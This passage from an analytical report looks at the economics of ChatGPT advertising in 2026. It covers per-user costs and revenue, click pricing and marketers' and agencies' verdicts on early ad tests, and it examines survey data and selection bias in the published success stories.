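The paper's title refers to OpenAI's costs. According to Rijo, the paper puts advertising revenue at about $1 per free user per year and the cost of running the model for that user at about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 in ad revenue per free user. Attracting more free users wouldn't close the gap, because each one adds more to costs than to revenue.

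The number of clicks OpenAI needs depends on what it can charge for them.

| Annual revenue per free user | Clicks needed at $0.26 | Clicks needed at $1.72 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 19 | 3 |
| $40 | 154 | 23 |

At a click-through rate of 1%, 154 clicks require 15,400 views a year, or 42 ads a day per free user. At $1.72 per click, about six ads a day would be enough. The cost of running the model may also fall, which would make the $5 easier to reach but not the $40.

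These calculations treat every advertiser like the average shop in the study. Software companies and other advertisers that pay more per click would reduce the number of ads OpenAI needs, provided enough conversations suit them.

OpenAI could also try to make each click more valuable. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management suggests that integrating ads more closely into ChatGPT's responses might make them more effective, but at the risk of losing users' trust. Better matching would be a safer start. If ad visitors bought as often as visitors from unpaid links did before ads were introduced, and their average order remained $240, each visit would bring in about $5.30. An advertiser could then pay about $1.56 per click, close to the $1.72 that the largest known account paid, and earn the same rate of return as on Google.

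## How search marketers judged the channel

Marketers had to decide whether to buy ChatGPT ads months before Kaiser and Schulze published what the ads had earned for shops, and many gave their opinions in public. A practitioner may notice things that datasets don't record, such as how a client's visitors behaved after the click, but the value of the opinion depends on what the person had seen and stood to gain. Those who commented in January did so before the first ad had run, while some who commented later in the year had spent thousands of dollars on the ads.

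### The January reactions

On 22 January, Search Engine Roundtable quoted questions that the search consultant Glenn Gabe had posted on X. Gabe asked what paying by the view "tell[s] you about clicks from ChatGPT", implying that a seller who expected many clicks would charge for them. He also asked whether anyone would pay for a view "with all the scraping going on". Search marketers knew about scraping, the automated collection of ChatGPT's answers, because some of their own tools do it.

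Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, pointed out that Google had handled its first search ads by hand too. He expected many advertisers to test the channel anyway, but thought the choice to charge for views rather than clicks was telling. In the same month, EMARKETER warned in *The Gradual, Then Sudden, Rise of Ads in AI* (2026) that "advertisers may not be the winners in this gold rush".

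Gabe was right that clicks would be scarce compared with search, although OpenAI may not have chosen to bill by the view for this reason. The scraping question is still open because OpenAI hasn't said how many automated views it filters out, but it became less important as advertisers moved to paying by the click.

Schwartz's expectations also held up. In March, Perloff described buyers placing orders by phone, spreadsheet and email (*OpenAI’s First Advertisers Can’t Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*). By late May, more than 1,400 US brands had tried the ads. EMARKETER's warning is consistent with the shop study, which found that visits from Google search ads brought in almost three times as much revenue as visits from ChatGPT ads (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*). The warning was broad, though, and the study covers only online shops.

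### The case for buying early

Robert Tadros, chief executive of the agency Impressive, made the boldest argument for buying early. He told AdNews in June that "this is early Google all over again" and that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient" (*Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*, 2026). Adthena makes the same comparison in *ChatGPT Ads vs Google AI Mode*, where it says early Google advertisers built leads that took competitors years to close. Both companies have a commercial interest in the channel, since Impressive is paid to run advertising and Adthena's article ends by offering a free trial of its ChatGPT ad data.

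Andy Lopez, head of marketing at the paint company BEHR, is a better source because he was spending his own company's money. In Digiday's *Marketers join OpenAI’s ad pilot, nudged by FOMO*, Lopez said BEHR wanted to build its skills now so that it wouldn't have to catch up later, which is a reason to buy ads even if the first ones don't make a profit.

Other buyers chose ChatGPT because of the questions people ask it. Bark Technologies, which helps parents monitor their children's online activity, started advertising in May after finding that parents were asking chatbots questions such as "Is Roblox safe?" Its marketing chief, Titania Jordan, said in Marketing Brew's *Advertisers testing ChatGPT are eager for more campaign control and measurement tools* that it "would be crazy to not test that channel". She also said it was too early to learn much from the results.

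Some marketers also hoped to find little competition. The agency Seer Interactive noted that a brand missing from ChatGPT's answer could still appear in the conversation through an ad. The ad can appear directly below an answer that mentions a competitor.

Wayvia, a company that tracks online sales for more than 2,000 brands, argued in Advertising Week's *ChatGPT’s Rocky Rollout Shows Brands Shouldn’t Rush Into AI Advertising* that there had never been a first-mover advantage, citing OpenAI's later Ads Manager and lower minimum spend. It still expected conversational AI to become important for advertisers.

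Prices in the first few months support Wayvia's view, since a brand that waited ten weeks could get more than twice as many views for its money at the lowest reported price. The comparison with Google also fails here, because early buyers in a click auction can benefit from having few competitors, but OpenAI's first buyers paid a high quoted price however few competitors they had.

The first buyers could learn little for their money because OpenAI gave them little more than view and click totals. Some of what they learned soon went out of date as the format and billing changed. The argument for learning early is stronger from May onwards, when advertisers could compare several ads by the sales or sign-ups that followed.

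### The case for waiting

Joseph Levi, chief executive of Noise Media Group, took the opposite view from Lopez in the same Digiday article. He didn't think the ads were "an absolute must or anything which brands need to overpay for". Digiday's agency sources suggested that brands might gain more from generative engine optimization (GEO), which means trying to get mentioned in the chatbot's answers without paying for an ad.

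Later sales data lend some support to this view. Visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links bought six times as often as visitors from ads. But a brand can buy an ad today, while agencies also charge for GEO work and it doesn't guarantee that the brand will appear in an answer.

The most common complaint in the spring was limited reporting on ad performance. When The Information reported in March that the first advertisers couldn't prove the ads worked, Gabe shared the findings and Search Engine Roundtable doubted that anyone was surprised. An executive cited in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users* said the ads appeared too rarely to judge.

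OpenAI answered part of the complaint in May with its conversion pixel. The AdNews article that quotes Tadros even ran under a headline claiming that ChatGPT ads had "closed the measurement gap". Buyers were less satisfied. Melnick, a marketer at the meat-delivery company ButcherBox, told Marketing Brew after the pixel launched that incrementality and scale were still the main questions. She also said that "the levers in ChatGPT are just low right now" and that Meta gave her a bit more control.

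Search marketers were already uneasy before ChatGPT carried ads. In the PPCSurvey "State of PPC" report, 53% said managing pay-per-click campaigns had become harder over two years, while 16% found it easier (Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey Says PPC Is Getting Harder*). The survey questioned 1,306 professionals between 17 November and 24 December 2025, according to EMARKETER's *How Agencies Worldwide Are Evolving in Response to AI and Automation* (2026). In another survey, of 182 US media buyers, 42% named reliance on "black box optimization" as a key risk of AI in media investment (McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy*). That question wasn't specific to ChatGPT, but a channel without keywords or a list of searches was bound to raise the same worry.

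Many advisers took positions between those of Tadros and Levi. In April, Search Engine Land's *Advertisers are testing ChatGPT ads* reported expert advice that brands needn't rush, though large ones might benefit from an early test. Paula Lopes of the Australian agency Avenue C wrote in AdNews' *Inside the ChatGPT Ads Beta* (2026) that new channels must earn their place "through evidence, not enthusiasm". Her agency accepted OpenAI's invitation to the beta but brought only two clients.

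This seems the most sensible position for 2026. A large advertiser could afford a small test and might learn from it. A small company with money for only one channel had little reason to choose one whose results it couldn't yet see.

### Performance advertisers and the move to clicks

Performance advertisers, which judge ads by sales or leads, had the clearest reason to stay out at first. *Inside the ChatGPT Ads Beta*, from the agency Direct Agents, says the risk of paying for impressions had kept them hesitant and that paying per click removed it. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, made the same point to Digiday in May, saying that if OpenAI shows an irrelevant ad, "that's our risk to take".

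With click billing, advertisers no longer pay for impressions that draw no clicks, but they still bear the risk that a click leads to nothing. David Dweck, president of the agency Go Fish Digital, told Digiday that his performance-focused clients would not accept a channel where they couldn't clearly see what people did after clicking. For those clients, the tracking pixel mattered as much as click billing.

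The early months also left some ill feeling. Digiday reported that advertisers treated the pilot almost like an early version of Google or Meta while OpenAI was still building the basics. Some buyers then dismissed the channel as "not ready" or "not worth it". OpenAI may have lost repeat business as a result, even after it had fixed some of the problems.

The form-building company Jotform is one performance advertiser that stayed. OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook* reports that Jotform's cost per click fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier level when it moved from campaigns aimed at views to ones aimed at clicks. The change in billing may not explain the whole drop, because click campaigns are also aimed at different users.

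### What agencies reported in August

By late August, agencies were posting weak results on LinkedIn, and MediaPost collected several. Localogy interviewed the heads of GrowthLine.

| Who | What they had run or heard of | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Jaffray, Choice OMG | $415, 60 clicks, no interested buyers | More like display than an "engaged channel" |
| Nicholas Verity, Cleverly | 57 reported clicks, no conversions | Couldn't justify more testing yet |
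| Daniel Johnson, We Scale Startups | Tests for a couple of clients | A "research budget", not a channel to scale |
| Ryan Edwards, Camino5 | Another company's test of about $1,000 | Missing visits were a common problem |
| Bob Sheehan and Brian Seskin, GrowthLine | $2,550, 314 clicks, one lead | Poor return on ad spend |

These tests were tiny, and Edwards was only repeating what he had heard.

The three campaigns with click counts had a total of 431 clicks and one lead. At the conversion rate of Google search ads in the shop study, that many clicks would produce about five conversions on average, with about a 4% chance of one or none. But the three campaigns are not a random sample, because people are more likely to complain on LinkedIn about a failed campaign than an ordinary one.

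The agencies' findings about what happened after the click are more useful, and three companies with different clients described the same problem. GrowthLine found that visitors left its client's site quickly, and Jaffray's visitors didn't engage with the content. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that SE Ranking, which ran a larger test, also found that the real difficulty came after the click.

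Jaffray blamed the channel's shortcomings on OpenAI's targeting, which should improve with more data. Sheehan and Seskin blamed the audience, which better software wouldn't change, because the subscribers advertisers most want to reach don't see the ads.

Even the critics didn't dismiss the channel. Verity expected the platform and its measurement to improve a lot within six months. MediaPost pointed out that OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate a few days after these complaints. The complaints and the revenue are compatible, since revenue measures what advertisers spend, and new testers can replace disappointed ones as a channel grows.

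### Why published cases may mislead

An agency can choose which results to publish. If it runs tests for ten clients and each has a one-in-five chance of doing well, the chance that at least one does well is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so the agency will usually have a success to write about. Fastline Marketing Group, itself a marketing company, warns in *A factual, non-commercial guide for marketers and business owners* that much of the commentary on ChatGPT ads comes from agencies and consultancies that benefit when marketers adopt new platforms.

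The agency Mindgruve took part in the closed beta. Its article *30 days on ChatGPT ads* lists questions for readers and says the ads are "a good match" for anyone who answers yes to three or more. One question is whether competitors appear in AI answers where the reader's brand doesn't, which is presumably true of most brands.

OpenAI selects its success stories as well. In the Jotform story, more than 10% of clicks led to a sign-up, and each sign-up cost about 30% less than one from paid search. Signing up for a form builder is a much smaller step than buying a pair of boots, so the rate isn't comparable with the 0.37% in the shop study. Jotform had also put in more work than most companies will, making more than 100 changes to its campaigns since April, including new landing pages that multiplied the sign-up rate by 2.5.

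The AI Ad Economy reported that Jotform was among the ten largest ChatGPT advertisers in Sensor Tower's spring data. This gives the story some outside support, since a company that keeps spending at that level probably believes its own figures.

### September's complaint and November's advice

On 8 September, Search Engine Journal published an article by Brooke Osmundson, a marketing director at Smith Micro Software, under a headline saying advertisers still didn't know what "good" looked like. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* also says there are no benchmarks yet.

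The article shows how opinions can change as spending grows. Hüseyin Ograk, who runs pay-per-click advertising at Hostinger, first reported purchases, strong engagement and clicks that cost no more than Google's. After spending nearly $70,000, he was worried about the click-through rate and found the traffic quality inconsistent. Ads for specific uses did better than broad messages. His verdict is one of the more valuable of the year because he worked for the advertiser, spent a substantial sum and published his doubts.

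Common Thread Collective, an agency, was more positive. It raised an online shop's spending from $7 a day to over $1,000 within about a month and reported a return of 3.3 to 6.8 times the ad spend. But its other figures, $19,000 to $38,000 in attributed revenue on $9,620 of ads, work out to 2.0 to 3.9 times, though the two sets may cover different periods. The top of each range is about twice the bottom, and the only difference the agency gives between the low and high revenue figures is the attribution model.

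Floyd Blaikie's team did more than most to check who had clicked. Using software that identifies the companies behind website visits, it traced 336 paid clicks to 146 organisations. Only five matched the kind of customer its business-to-business campaign wanted, which Ads Manager alone would not have shown. At the campaign's average price per click, the clicks cost about C$3,120, or C$624 for each suitable organisation.

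*ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 25 November 2026) tells advertisers to base decisions on qualified leads and sales, because cheap clicks and benchmarks from Google search can mislead. If clicks cost $3 and one in 200 becomes a qualified lead, a lead costs $600. If clicks cost $9 but one in 40 becomes a qualified lead, a lead costs $360, so the campaign with the more expensive clicks is the better one.

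The advice is sound but hard for a small advertiser to follow. At one lead per 200 clicks, a company needs about 2,000 clicks to get ten leads, which would cost $6,000 at $3 per click. Most of the August critics had stopped long before reaching that many clicks.

### What surveys asked

Surveys should be less selective than LinkedIn posts, but the available ones mostly cover plans. The best-known ones come from Mediaocean, which sells advertising software. It surveyed 320 marketing professionals in November 2025 for its *2026 Advertising Outlook Report* (2026). Of these, 54% planned to spend more on "AI media", meaning ads on AI agents and platforms, and 47% planned to spend more on search (PPC Land's *Marketers bet on AI media despite struggling with generative AI adoption*). OpenAI hadn't yet announced its ad test, so hardly anyone could have been judging ChatGPT ads from experience.

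PPC Land accurately emphasised that AI media had overtaken search. MediaPost's *Marketers Plan Biggest Ad Boosts In Digital, Social, CTV* (2026) also accurately stated in its headline that AI would "lag", because streaming television and display advertising each had 63%.

Neither figure measures how much money would move. A company that spends $10 million on search and raises that by 5% adds $500,000. If it also puts its first $50,000 into ChatGPT ads, it counts equally as a company planning to increase spending on each.

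Mediaocean repeated the survey in May 2026 with 312 people from brands, agencies, media companies and technology providers (*2026 H2 Market Report*, 2026). The share planning to spend more on AI media rose six points to 60%, according to PPC Land's *AI media leads H2 ad investment plans as implementation gap widens*. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the change is nearly eight points, so the rise could be due to chance. Some respondents worked for companies that sell advertising rather than buy it.

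Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of ChatGPT advertisers' satisfaction. Companies' actions after their first test are a reasonable substitute.

Best Buy's share of ChatGPT ad views fell from 28.3% in the first week to below 2% by early April and zero by mid-May. Home Depot's share rose from less than 1% at the start to more than 4% at the end of May, and the company was among the ten largest advertisers in July. The two retailers evidently reached different decisions about the pilot, although Best Buy may simply have finished a planned short test.

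Sensor Tower data in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools* suggest that many early advertisers stopped after testing the channel. Sensor Tower had counted more than 1,400 brands by late May. In July it counted just over 820 advertisers, nearly 20% of them new, so about 660 had advertised before. Fewer than half of the earlier brands therefore appear to have been advertising in July. The true share may be higher, because the July list includes parent companies, such as Booking Holdings, that own several brands.

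### Where the budgets came from

OpenAI didn't ask advertisers for their search budgets in the spring, even after it began selling clicks. Awan told Digiday that ChatGPT was "a different kind of a place" from a social feed or pure search. Digiday's less flattering explanation was that advertisers who moved money from search would expect results as good as Google's, and OpenAI couldn't yet measure its results, whereas it only had to satisfy the curiosity of advertisers spending test budgets.

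At least some of the money came from elsewhere. Dweck said clients preparing to start on ChatGPT were taking money from their budgets for programmatic display, the automated buying of ad space across many websites. If that was typical, publishers lost more than Google did. Johnson's phrase "research budget" also suggests spending that a company doesn't expect to earn back directly.

In January, Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 387 marketers and asked where the budget for new approaches such as "AI discovery" came from. BCG's *The New Era of Marketing Partnerships* concludes that paid media was not the only source. Google had an interest in the answer, and the survey came before the first ChatGPT ads.

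Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*, but that doesn't show whether advertisers moved money from search to ChatGPT. Google's search business takes in tens of billions of dollars a quarter, and ChatGPT ads were still earning too little to noticeably change Google's results, even if all the money spent on them had come out of search budgets.

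By September, whether to move search budgets to ChatGPT ads had become a practical question. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Aren't Paid Search*, advised marketers to decide what the channel was for, where its budget would come from and how they would judge success before they moved money from search campaigns that worked. On 16 November, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, found that revenue and survey data still didn't show how much spending had left search.

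### The same ad, judged by a brand and by a shop

Some of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from the ads. Alice Baker, a search specialist at Sierra Six Media, said in Zappi's *Who is advertising on ChatGPT* that the ad is "not there to win the click" but to support a decision already forming. The electronics retailer Newegg, quoted on an OpenAI page for advertisers, wanted to be "part of the conversation" when people research a purchase. Neither statement includes a sales figure, and neither speaker would necessarily consider a low click-through rate a failure.

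Jaffray spent $415 on his campaign and found no interested buyers, which is a loss for a shop that wants immediate orders. A brand would look instead at the nearly 9,000 views he got for about $46 per thousand, more than twice as many as he had expected.

The brand still has to ask whether those views were worth at least three times Meta's usual price. They may have been if readers were choosing a product at the time, but for a campaign this size, a survey to find out would cost more than the ads.
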